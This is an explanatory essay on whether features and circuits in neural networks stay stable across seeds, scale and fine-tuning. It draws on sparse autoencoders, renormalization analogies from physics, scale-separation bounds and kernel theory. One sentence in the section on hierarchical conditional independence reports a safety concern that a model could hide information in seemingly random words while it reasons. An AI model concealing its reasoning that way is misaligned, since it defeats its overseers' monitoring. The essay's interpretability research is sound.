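# The stability of neural network features and circuits under changes of scale and training

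## Features, circuits and what it means for them to be stable

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A large language model has billions of weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), too many for anyone to follow one by one, so researchers describe networks in coarser units. Features are the properties of an input that a network represents internally, and circuits are the groups of connected parts that carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. Finding these units takes a lot of work, and researchers would have to repeat much of it if the units disappeared whenever somebody retrained the network, enlarged it or adapted it to a new task. Some researchers hope that features and circuits are more stable than that. They compare them to the variables that physicists use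 for matter at large scales, such as the pressure of a gas, which stay useful whatever the individual molecules are doing. Whether the comparison holds is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what it means for a unit to stay "the same".

### The parts of a network

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list on. A common non-linear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and a single position in the list is a neuron. A layer with 512 neurons turns every input into a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the neurons.

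Most language models are transformers. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back. Attention layers contain several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. One part of a head's weights determines which tokens it draws on, and another determines what it copies. The other layers, called MLP layers, process each token's vector separately. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a head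 often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions.

### Three claims from 2020

The question of stability in its present form goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that studied the vision network InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. It put forward three claims, which it labelled speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, known as universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

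One closely studied feature is the curve detector, a neuron that fires when part of an image contains a curved edge at a certain angle. The evidence for this interpretation is unusually thorough. When researchers optimised an image to make the neuron fire, curves appeared in it. When they rotated a photograph that had made the neuron fire, it gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started. In the circuit they described, a curve detector receives positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors placed along the arc, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. When they set a curve detector's weights by hand to match this description, it behaved much like the original.

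They had much less evidence for universality. They had found curve detectors, and a second kind of neuron that responds to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four vision architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that better evidence would require characterising several features closely, showing that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many networks, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation is not enough because two neurons in different networks may fire on nearly the same images and still detect different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies.

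Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research would survive without universality but become a different kind of research. If the strongest form of the claim were true, researchers could make a periodic table of visual features and look up each new network's features in it. If the claim were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of important models to study and hope that these "stop changing every year".

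### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Neurons are a poor guide to features. The 2020 essay already described one InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly so. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features, but one active feature then looks like slight activity in several others.

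Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their model compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction the model assigns to one feature. When the features were active most of the time, a model with five features and two dimensions learned to store the two most important ones at right angles and drop the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the model stored additional ones in overlapping directions. Sparse features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU, helped by a negative bias b, removes small amounts of interference. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

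If real networks do store features this way, somebody has to search for the directions. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an activation vector x passes through three steps:

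c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The encoder (first line) computes a coefficient cᵢ for every dictionary entry, most of them zero. The decoder (second line) adds up the entries fᵢ, weighted by these coefficients, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts M and b to reduce the loss L, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus the sum of the coefficients multiplied by α, a number the researcher chooses. Switching on one more entry with coefficient 0.5 therefore lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than 0.5α. A larger α gives fewer active entries and poorer reconstructions. Cunningham and colleagues also held the length of every fᵢ fixed, since the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by using longer entries with smaller coefficients.

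A dictionary entry is called a latent. It is a candidate feature, which the network may or may not use. One latent in a small language model fired on apostrophes, and when Cunningham and colleagues removed it, the model's prediction of a following "s" dropped more than any other, which is good evidence that the latent had a real effect. But the same dictionary had two more apostrophe latents, one for contexts such as "we'll" and one for contexts such as "don't", so what a reader might count as one feature appeared as three.

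How finely the dictionary divides activations into features depends partly on its size, which the researcher also chooses. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons, and studied one of 4,096 in detail. The training loss has no term for how the network later uses the activations. Bricken and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because they could then use a latent's later effects as an independent check on it. They took no firm position on whether networks are composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, but they leaned towards the first view because similar features turned up in different models. Stability is therefore part of the evidence that features exist.

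### A unit that survives: sound in a crystal

Physics has many cases in which a coarse description stands on its own, and sound in a crystal is one of the simplest. Consider a single line of atoms, each of mass *m*, a distance *a* apart, and treat the bonds between neighbours as springs of stiffness *C*. Every atom pulls on the next, so the positions of the atoms are awkward variables. The amplitudes of the waves that can run along the line are much better ones, because each wave oscillates independently of the rest, with frequency

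ω(k) = 2√(C/m) · |sin(ka/2)|

where *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength. For waves much longer than the spacing between atoms, the sine almost equals its argument, and the formula reduces to ω = vk with v = a√(C/m). Three facts about the atoms have collapsed into one number, the speed of sound. Doubling both the mass and the stiffness changes every atom and every bond, and a long wave travels exactly as fast as before.

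A solid block works similarly. *Scale invariant solids* (2019) derives the speeds of its two kinds of sound wave from two elastic moduli, which measure how the material resists compression and shear, without further information about its microscopic make-up. *Effective Field Theories for Material Media* (Esposito, Nicolis and Penco, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the complicated short-distance physics enters only through a few effective parameters that one can determine once for a given material and then use everywhere. This works because moving a whole crystal sideways meets no restoring force, whatever kind of atom it is made of. A very long wave is locally almost such a movement, so its frequency must fall towards zero as the wavelength grows, as *Nonrelativistic effective Lagrangians* explains.

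The description is accurate only for waves much longer than the atomic spacing, and the formula gives the exact error at each wavelength. At a wavelength of 20 atomic spacings, the simple law ω = vk overstates the frequency by 0.4 percent. At two spacings, the shortest wavelength the line can carry, it overstates the frequency by 57 percent. Because sound depends so little on the atoms, measuring it reveals little about them.

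A low-energy unit in a neural network is a variable like the long sound wave in a crystal. It remains when the fine detail is dropped, and together with a few others it is enough to predict large-scale behaviour. In this analogy, the weights correspond to the atoms, features and circuits correspond to the waves, and the behaviour to predict might be a model's loss or its performance on some task. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building interpretability tools on this idea using renormalization, the physicists' method for deciding which details can be dropped. According to the paper, if networks had a property like universality in physics, their effective features and the order of importance of those features should not change wildly under small changes in data, starting weights or architecture. It adds that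 there is no fundamental reason why networks must behave this way. Without a symmetry argument like the one for the crystal, researchers have to rely mostly on experiments to establish whether features are stable.

### What might change

"Small changes" can mean several different things. The mildest are changes to the analysis alone, such as training a second SAE on the same activations from a different random start, or repeating a circuit analysis with slightly different settings. Since the network hasn't changed, different results mean that either the method is unreliable or the network has several equally good descriptions. They also limit what one can conclude from the other kinds of change, because a method that gives different results on the same network will also show differences between any two networks.

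Retraining from a new seed goes further. The seed is the random number that sets a training run's starting weights and often the order of its data; the architecture and the data themselves stay the same. This is the closest counterpart to replacing a material's atoms while keeping the material. A larger network also changes the architecture, so its components no longer match the smaller network's one to one. For example, layer 7 of a 12-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 48-layer model.

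Longer training and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, for instance to make a model follow instructions) both change the weights of an existing network. Every neuron and head keeps its place, so one can follow it from one checkpoint to the next. Longer training continues with the same kind of data and the same objective, while fine-tuning usually changes one or both. Whether features and circuits survive fine-tuning matters in practice to anyone who has analysed a base model and wants to rely on the analysis after a developer has adapted the model.

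### Five levels of sameness

Two networks can be similar in several ways, so saying that they share a feature or a circuit means little without specifying the kind of similarity.

| Level | Two networks match if |
|---|---|
| Component | the neuron or head at a given position does the same job in both |
| Direction | a given feature lies along the same vector in the activations of both |
| Subspace | a group of features spans the same plane (or larger space) in both, however the single vectors lie within it |
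| Algorithm | both compute the same intermediate quantities and combine them in the same way, wherever these are located |
| Behaviour | both give the same outputs for the same inputs |

A small example shows how the levels differ. Suppose that network A has a two-dimensional residual stream, which stores how strongly a verb is plural along (1, 0) and how strongly it is past tense along (0, 1). A verb with plural 3 and past 1 gives the vector (3, 1). A later layer recovers the plural value by taking the dot product of this vector with the reading weights (1, 0), which gives 3.

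Network B is network A rotated by 45 degrees. It stores "plural" along (0.71, 0.71) and "past" along (−0.71, 0.71), and its later layer's reading weights are rotated by the same angle. The same verb now gives (1.41, 2.83), and the later layer again recovers 3, apart from rounding. A and B behave identically on every input, run the same algorithm, and have features that span the same plane, but neither feature keeps its direction. A researcher who looked at single coordinates would find one in A that tracks only "plural", while each coordinate in B would mix "plural" and "past". In a three-dimensional stream, a suitable rotation would also have moved the plane.

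Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating a transformer's residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, doesn't change what the model does. Neurons that pass through a ReLU are more constrained, because the function acts on each coordinate separately and a general rotation would alter the result. They can still be renumbered if their weights move with them. Two training runs from different seeds have no reason to arrive at the same numbering or rotation, so a failure to match components or raw directions across seeds means little. The same failure across a round of fine-tuning is informative, because the numbering carries over.

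Researchers who compare separately trained networks usually have to find the rotation that best aligns the two spaces first, or else check whether two features fire on the same inputs. The second method again makes it hard to tell a feature for fur from a feature for dogs, because the two often fire on the same inputs. It also makes the word "feature" ambiguous. Greenspan and colleagues note that the word can mean either a property of the data that a model can learn or the part of the model that represents it. Two networks may both detect that a text is in French but represent that property in different ways.

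Matching behaviour is even weaker evidence that two networks work the same way. For example, to decide whether the sum of two whole numbers is even, one network might add them and check the last digit, while another might check whether each number is odd or even and see if the two answers match. Their outputs would always be the same, although only the first network computes the sum. Each finding in the following sections applies to one of these five levels, and extending it to another requires a further argument or experiment.

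## The conditions for ignoring fine detail

Renormalization is a method for repeatedly coarsening the description of a system while tracking how each parameter changes. An inaccurate clock can illustrate the steps.

Suppose that the clock gains or loses a few seconds each day, that the daily errors x₁, x₂ and so on are independent draws from one distribution, and that the owner only cares how far out the clock will be after 1,024 days. The scale is time. The cutoff is the shortest period that the description still resolves, which is one day at the start. A round of renormalization doubles the cutoff by replacing each pair of neighbouring days with one variable:

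y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

The coarse-graining step keeps the sum of the two errors and drops their difference, which has no effect on the total. The rescaling step divides the sum by √2 so that y has the same spread as x. This makes the new description comparable with the old one and allows another round. Ten rounds lead from single days to blocks of 1,024 days.

| Property of the distribution | Effect of one round | Effect of ten rounds |
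|---|---|---|
| Mean | grows 1.41 times | grows 32 times |
| Standard deviation | none | none |
| Skewness (how lopsided it is) | shrinks 1.41 times | shrinks 32 times |
| Excess kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) | shrinks 2 times | shrinks 1,024 times |

The mean is relevant because its effect grows as the description gets coarser. Skewness and kurtosis are irrelevant because their effects shrink, and the standard deviation is marginal because its effect stays the same. In a physical system the parameters are usually couplings, the strengths with which the parts act on each other, and physicists call the way these change from round to round a flow. A flow can end at a fixed point, a description that another round leaves unchanged. For clocks with no average drift, the fixed point is the bell curve. Very different daily distributions all lead to it, which physicists call universality.

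For the clock, we can also calculate a limit on the inaccuracy caused by ignoring the details. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the chance that the total error stays below any given threshold differs from the bell curve's prediction by less than 0.48R/√n, where n is the number of days and R is the average cubed size of a day's deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. With R at most 2 and n = 1,024, the prediction is wrong by less than 3 percentage points, even for a distribution designed to make it fail.

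The guarantee depends on the days being independent. If one hidden fault pushed every day's error in the same direction, the errors would add up instead of averaging out. The corresponding condition in physics is locality, meaning that parts interact mostly with their neighbours. A badly chosen procedure can fail even in a local system. Greenspan and colleagues mention a two-dimensional grid of spins, which are tiny magnets that point up or down. Removing some of the spins through an exact calculation leaves the others interacting over long distances, and deleting those long-distance interactions by hand gives wrong answers.

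### What a scheme for networks needs

A comparable procedure for neural networks would start from a set of candidate features. Greenspan and colleagues count almost anything as a candidate if it can be computed from a network's inputs, weights, activations or gradients and then followed through the coarse-graining. The researcher also has to supply a scale with a cutoff, and an observable with an error budget. For example, the observable might be the loss on French text, and the budget an increase of 0.01. The procedure should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it dropped.

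The scale is the hardest of these to supply. It should follow how the network itself organises information. The clearest case is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in stages. Broad composition appears while there is still a lot of noise and texture only near the end, so the noise level orders the features from coarse to fine. In a language model, the topic and the speaker stay the same over long stretches of text while grammar changes from word to word, which suggests length of text as a scale. Kernel modes, the independent patterns into which a wide network's function can be split, provide another scale, since some are much easier to learn than others. Greenspan and colleagues don't accept single settings such as width, learning rate or SAE dictionary size as scales. In their view, these settings instead help to determine what sort of hierarchy a network forms.

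They also distinguish the cutoff in the network from the cutoff in the analysis. A trained network has limited capacity and data, so some structure is too fine for it to have learned. An analysis tool adds its own limit, such as the size of a dictionary. Ideally the tool resolves nothing finer than the network does, because any finer detail would be noise.

Finally, the scheme needs a measure of locality, or how close parts are to each other. Tokens may be close because they are neighbours in a sentence, documents because they have similar content, and inputs because they produce similar activations. If the measure doesn't match how the parts affect one another, coarse-graining can produce a shorter description that is no easier to understand.

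### Scale separation as an inequality

Split a network's internal state into a coarse part c, which the description keeps, and a fine part f, which it drops. If X is the observable, scale separation requires that

|X(c, f′) − X(c, f)| ≤ ε  for all f and f′ within a permitted range

In other words, if the coarse part stays the same, no permitted change to the fine part can move X by more than ε. Greenspan and colleagues want this bound to hold for improbable and potentially catastrophic changes as well as typical ones. They also describe a weaker, probabilistic version, which they consider more attainable.

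The inequality would almost never hold without the permitted range, because a large enough change to almost any activation will disrupt a network. Suppose X is a weighted sum of activations, and the weight on one fine direction is 0.01. If the activation along this direction never changes by more than 5, it can't move X by more than 0.05. With a weight of 10, the same change could move X by 50. So a direction isn't safe to drop just because activations vary little along it. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, ranks directions by this variation alone, regardless of how later layers use them. In a deep network, the effective weight also changes from input to input because the later layers are non-linear, so a bound that holds for all inputs is much harder to prove than in this example.

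### Hierarchical conditional independence and closure

Greenspan and colleagues need a reason why such a bound would hold, and they look for it in a property they call hierarchical conditional independence. Its core is the approximate equation

p(X | c, f) ≈ p(X | c)

Fine variables can be ignored when they add almost nothing to a prediction of the observable made from the coarse variables. This condition is hierarchical, meaning that it should hold at every step up in scale. Given the coarse variables, fine details in one region must also be nearly independent of distant regions.

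Ordinary text can easily violate this condition. Suppose the coarse variables record only that a document is a French cookery book. The exact wording of chapter 1 should then be of little use in predicting chapter 9. But if chapter 1 introduces a cook named Hélène, the model needs her name eight chapters later, so the name would have to become a coarse variable too. A more worrying case, which Greenspan and colleagues list among the concerns of safety researchers, is a model that hides information in seemingly random words while it reasons in text. The choice of words would look like noise to an observer, even though later steps depended on it.

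Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give exact conditions under which a coarse level is self-contained, a property they call closure. They consider a system with a detailed state Sₜ at each time t and a summary Zₜ computed from it. The summary is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of S; future of Z)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the equation holds, somebody who knows the whole detailed history can't predict the summary any better than somebody who knows only the summary's own history.

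In a simple weather model, each day is dry, drizzly or very wet, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. A summary records only whether it rains. If the chance of a dry day is 0.3 after either a drizzly day or a very wet one, the summary is closed. If the chance is 0.5 after a drizzly day and 0.1 after a very wet one, knowing which kind of rain fell improves the forecast, and closure fails.

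Causal closure is about control. It holds when the summary captures every difference in the detailed history that affects the summary's future. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, illustrates something like this with programming, where changing the code reliably controls the hardware, whatever the individual electrons are doing. Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent.

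Computational closure is a weaker condition, and the one they connect with renormalization. The simplest model that predicts a process as well as possible treats two histories as the same whenever they lead to the same forecasts. A summary is computationally closed if merging states of this model for the detailed system gives the corresponding model for the summary. One can then derive the upper level's theory from the lower level's. For summaries of the current state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse isn't true. Computational closure can also fail when a system leaves its usual statistical state, while the two stronger kinds of closure still hold. This difference would matter for a network that receives unfamiliar inputs.

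Closure is stricter than scale separation in one respect, since it leaves no room for error. If the two probabilities in the weather example were 0.30 and 0.32, closure would fail, but the inequality would hold for the chance of a dry day tomorrow with ε = 0.02. Closure is too easy to satisfy in another respect. Rosas and colleagues point out that a summary that tracks pure noise is informationally closed, because nothing could predict it better than its own past. Choosing an observable excludes such summaries. They also define closure over the histories that a system actually produces, while a safety guarantee should also cover states that appear only when somebody interferes. Their conditions support conclusions about interference only if one observes the system completely. Networks are a favourable case because researchers can record every activation.

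Greenspan and colleagues cite a later result that a suitable symmetry in a system's dynamics guarantees closed levels. A trained language model has no obvious symmetry of this kind.

### How a scheme can fail

If dropping the supposedly irrelevant components changes the observable by much more than ε, the scheme may have used the wrong scale, for instance by sorting features by how often they fire although the network's hierarchy runs from topics to single words. The cutoff may be in the wrong place, so that one coarse feature covers several things that the network processes differently. Or the measure of relevance may not fit the computation, as when principal component analysis discards a low-variance direction that a later layer weights heavily. A researcher could correct any of these problems by changing the scheme.

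Greenspan and colleagues list one more possibility, which physicists call a dangerously irrelevant variable. It shrinks under coarse-graining like any irrelevant variable, but setting it to zero changes the large-scale behaviour completely. The textbook example is a formula for the energy of a magnet with magnetisation m:

E(m) = −rm² + um⁴

When the magnet is cold enough, r is positive and the energy is lowest at a magnetisation of m = √(r/2u). Because u is in the denominator, it can't be dropped from this calculation, even though in more than four dimensions it shrinks with every round of renormalization and the usual rule would allow dropping it. With r = 1, reducing u from 0.5 to 0.005 raises the magnetisation from 1 to 10, and with u = 0 the energy has no minimum.

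Whether anybody notices the mistake depends on which observable they measure. In this formula the sign of r alone determines whether the magnet is magnetised, so an experimenter who checked only that would conclude that u doesn't matter. Greenspan and colleagues also treat variables like u as a reason to choose observables carefully. A comparable component of a network might contribute almost nothing to normal outputs but keep some activation from growing out of control. This case is hypothetical, and Greenspan and colleagues offer no example from a trained model.

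Greenspan and colleagues limit their claims about networks in other ways too. They expect rigorous scale separation in toy models and under restricted conditions, and accept that guarantees may weaken in realistic settings. Even a good coarse description may need many features. They don't say that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory, or that the space of possible networks must contain fixed points. Their research agenda calls for a toy model of renormalization and a general-purpose tool based on it, but leaves developing both to future work.

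### Objections to the analogy

The most basic objection is that networks lack the distance and energy that physics uses to define scale. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay in favour of using field theory in interpretability, leaves open whether the parts of a network are more like particles colliding in a detector or spins fixed to a lattice, what "local" would mean for them, and where the natural cutoff lies. It names at least three competing scales: width, depth and some characteristic scale of the data. Attention makes locality even harder to define, because it connects tokens thousands of words apart in one step. Greenspan and colleagues reply that a model's natural scale has to be discovered, and that in physics many different schemes lead to the same large-scale theory, so a rough choice is often good enough. The first point is reasonable, but the second assumes that a rough choice works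 as well for networks as it does for physical systems, which is part of what needs to be shown.

A field theorist who commented on the essay objected that it didn't name a regulator. In quantum field theory, calculations of measurable quantities often give infinite results, and a regulator makes them finite, for example by excluding energies above a limit. A real network has finitely many weights, so it doesn't need a regulator for this purpose. But the objection still has some force, because physicists also check that their final predictions don't depend on the regulator. The nearest equivalent of a regulator in interpretability is the analyst's choice of dictionary size or variance threshold. A conclusion about a model's behaviour that changes whenever the analyst changes this setting is an artifact of the setting.

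Renormalization also can't be run backwards. One can't identify a mechanism from the coarse law it produces, just as one can infer little about atoms from the speed of sound. This matters to somebody who wants to know which circuit produces an answer, but not to somebody who only wants to know that hidden details can't push a model's error rate above a limit, since any mechanism that respects the limit will do. To identify the circuit, the observable would have to include internal quantities, such as the intermediate results of a calculation, so the description would keep more variables.

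Another worry is that the characteristic scales of a network may lie too close together. The atoms in a solid are less than a billionth of a metre apart and an audible sound wave in it is metres long, which leaves an enormous gap for the cutoff. A network may have no such gap. Suppose that its components have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, falling as 1/k². Keeping the first 10 leaves out about 6 percent of the total strength, and keeping the first 100 leaves out about 0.6 percent, but the list has no natural stopping point. A researcher can still pick a cutoff that satisfies a given error budget, but a tighter budget requires many more components, and the boundary between relevant and irrelevant is then set by the error the researcher will tolerate rather than by the network. Greenspan and colleagues point to gaps in some measured spectra, though they think these probably capture only part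 of the hierarchy in the data.

One reader of *Renormalization Redux* asked whether field theory, given chemical measurements from every point in a tiger's body, could tell one tissue from another, even if it could describe the tiger's overall thermodynamics. This is a good question because renormalization works best on large numbers of similar parts, and training may have made the parts of a network as different as organs. The reply was that solid-state physicists already deal with irregular materials. They work out a theory for the regular metal, treat distant impurities as statistical noise, and handle the few nearest ones individually. Similarly, one might describe a model's behaviour as a handful of particular circuits on top of an averaged background. This would keep circuits as units and use renormalization for everything around them, which seems to me the more plausible approach.

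### Worst-case and average-case theories

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also take physics as their model, but they want a mathematical theory of training that predicts aggregate quantities such as a network's performance. They argue that such a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. It favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. They have some reason for this preference, because classical learning theory provided guarantees for simple models, but deep networks then turned out to learn much better than those guarantees could explain.

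A theory can meet one of the two aims and fail the other even when all the measurements are correct. Dropping some fine detail might raise a model's loss by 0.001 on average over a million texts. That increase could be 0.001 on every text, or 10 on a hundred texts and zero on the rest. An average-case theory that predicted 0.001 would be right both times, but with ε = 0.01 the inequality would hold only in the first case. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture. Greenspan and colleagues, however, want to rule out special cases in which a small mechanism causes dangerous behaviour.

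The programmes also make different use of universality. Simon and colleagues mention renormalization as the usual explanation of universal behaviour in physics, but suggest that convergent evolution is also an apt comparison, since species that face similar problems tend to find similar solutions. If networks share features for the reason renormalization suggests, their fine details should have little effect. But networks could also share features because the same solutions work well everywhere, as in convergent evolution, and each could still depend heavily on its own details. Finding the same feature in two networks is therefore no evidence of scale separation in either.

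Simon and colleagues nevertheless regard interpretability as complementary to their own work, and cite Greenspan and colleagues among those calling for firmer foundations. Their open problems include how to define a feature formally. Applying the inequality also requires such a definition, because without one there is no principled way to divide a network's state into c and f.

Researchers can test a proposed division by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and measuring how far the observable moves, as Greenspan and colleagues suggest. A single input on which it moves by more than ε refutes the bound. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no violation, one can be 95 percent confident only that violations occur on fewer than about one in a thousand inputs of the same kind. This estimate doesn't apply to inputs chosen by an adversary.

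## Networks simple enough to calculate

For a few idealised networks, researchers can calculate the effect of the dropped detail instead of estimating it from samples. Most of these calculations assume very wide layers. The output of a wide layer is a sum over thousands of neurons, so the peculiarities of single neurons average out. Simon and colleagues compare such limits to the one physicists take when they treat a gas as having infinitely many particles.

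In one common version of the infinite-width limit, the trained network is equivalent to a kernel method. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from the known answers for similar ones. The architecture and the spread of the random starting weights determine the kernel before training begins.

### Kernel modes and their cutoff

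Every kernel has modes, which are patterns over the inputs. If we replace a mode's value at each input x with a sum of its values at all inputs, weighted by their similarity to x, we get the same pattern multiplied by a number λₖ, the mode's eigenvalue. For instance, if the inputs lie evenly around a circle and similarity depends only on distance, the modes are waves around the circle. Any function the network can compute is a sum of modes, and a mode with a larger eigenvalue takes fewer examples to learn.

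Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, work with eigenvalues that follow a power law, as they do for many real datasets:

λₖ ∝ k^(−1−α)

Here k is the mode's place in the ranking, and a larger α makes the eigenvalues fall faster. The network trains on P examples by gradient descent with random noise of strength κ and a penalty on large weights. On average it learns the following fraction of mode k:

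λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

The fraction is one half where λₖ equals κ/P. With the constant in the power law set to one, this happens at

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

This is the network's own cutoff, the limit of what it can resolve with its data. For α = 1, κ = 1 and P = 10,000, the cutoff is at mode 100.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Fraction learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 33 | 0.0009 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 50% |
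| 300 | 0.00001 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1% |

Four times as many examples would move the cutoff to mode 200.

In this limit the modes don't affect one another, so leaving out mode 1,000 changes nothing about mode 10. We lose only the little that the network had learned about the dropped modes, and we can add up that loss. Suppose that the squared size of the target function's component in mode k falls as 1/k³, which corresponds to the special case that Peraza Coppola and colleagues focus on for simplicity. Dropping all modes above 1,000 then raises the squared error of the network's average prediction by about 0.01 percent, dropping those above 300 raises it by about 1 percent, and dropping those above 100 raises it by about 50 percent. This is scale separation with a known ε, but ε bounds an average over inputs, and the effects of many small dropped modes could add up on a single unusual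 input.

The table also shows that the cutoff is gradual. The learned fraction falls from 90 to 10 percent over a ninefold range of k, and neighboring eigenvalues near mode 100 differ by only 2 percent. A smaller α makes the cutoff even more gradual. At α = 0.2, the value that Peraza Coppola and colleagues use in their simulations, the same fall takes a 39-fold range. So the formula gives a natural scale but doesn't divide the modes into two distinct groups. A post on Fruit of Preterition, a personal blog, proposes grouping the parts of a network with a related kernel and using a gap between its eigenvalues to set the number of groups. Its author hasn't tested the idea, and eigenvalues that follow a smooth power law would have no such gap.

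### Letting the modes interact

In a network of finite width, the modes do affect one another. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent this with one extra term, which is proportional to the fourth power of the prediction error and has a small strength U. The term can represent either the leading effect of finite width or a change in the loss function. To renormalize, they remove a thin slice of the least learnable modes, adjust U and the ratio P/κ to compensate for their removal, and rescale k so that the cutoff returns to its old value. They repeat these steps until only learnable modes remain.

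U grows during this procedure, which makes it relevant. But more data makes more modes learnable, so there are fewer slices to remove and U grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as the number of examples increases, and both approach the solvable network with U = 0. Peraza Coppola and colleagues derive this universality. It differs from the clock's because additional data, rather than a coarser view of the same data, makes the detail unimportant.

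The objection that networks lack locality also applies to this calculation, because the extra term couples every mode to every other, however far apart they are in the ranking. Unlike a coupling in an ordinary physical theory, U therefore doesn't grow at a single well-defined rate. Peraza Coppola and colleagues could only show that the rate lies within a range, but this is enough to classify U as relevant whenever the whole range is positive.

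They checked the theory in simulations. With everything else fixed, cutting the number of examples from 1,000 to 500 made the errors larger. They then used their equations to calculate new values of κ and U for the smaller dataset. With these values, the network trained on 500 examples had nearly the same average error in each shared mode as the one trained on 1,000. Changing these two values compensated for all the modes that the smaller system lacked, as an effective description is supposed to allow.

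These results hold only for weakly non-linear networks under strong regularization, meaning that κ is large enough to keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. The calculation also ignores differences between random datasets, so it gives identical errors on training data and new data and can't describe overfitting. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add that the effect of U fades slowly and may still be considerable for any realistic amount of data. A further problem for interpretability is that the network all the others come to resemble has a fixed kernel and learns no features.

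### How a wide network can fail to learn features

The reason is a matter of scaling, and the calculation appears in an appendix by Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. Consider a network whose last hidden layer has N neurons with inputs hᵢ:

f = (s/√N) · Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU(hᵢ)

The factor s sets the scale of the output. Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. With s = 1 and N = 10,000, the factor in front of the sum is 1/100. If every neuron shifts by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the sum changes by 100 and the output by 1. With a million neurons, a shift of 0.001 each is enough. As the width goes to infinity, the shift of each neuron goes to zero. The network still fits its data, but no neuron learns to detect anything it didn't already detect at its random start.

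The remedy is to shrink s with the width, setting s = 1/√N. The factor in front of the sum is then 1/N, so the output is an average over the neurons. At any width, this average can change by 1 only if typical neurons change by about 1. Researchers call this choice mean-field scaling. A more general form, which covers transformers, is called the maximal update parametrization (μP). The learning rate must change to match, and in the version above it has to grow in proportion to N.

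In the μP limit, the neurons of a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. This distribution changes during training but doesn't depend on the seed. Neither does the layer's feature kernel, which is the average over neurons of the product of each neuron's activations on two inputs. The theory can therefore predict what share of neurons perform a given function, but not what a particular neuron does.

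### A test at realistic widths

Vyas and colleagues tested whether networks of ordinary size are close to this limit. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, which has about five million small pictures, and on about a million photographs from ImageNet. They also trained transformers on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on web text. Within each task they varied only the width (for a transformer, the dimension of its residual stream) and used μP throughout. They mostly avoided repeating data, because repetition leads to overfitting. They compared the networks' losses, predictions on individual test inputs, feature kernels, distributions of neuron inputs and attention matrices, which record the weight given to every other token when processing each token.

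On CIFAR-5m, networks with a width of only 128 behaved almost like much wider ones for a whole pass through the data. Similar behavior required a width of about 512 on ImageNet, over four passes with heavily altered copies of the images, and about 4,000 on Wikitext-103, over one pass. Practical models reach these widths; GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288. The networks also matched in their internal measurements. In the image networks, the distribution of neuron inputs started as a bell curve and changed shape during training, and the new shape was nearly the same at every width. Networks with fixed-kernel scaling didn't match one another at these widths, so the result depends on μP.

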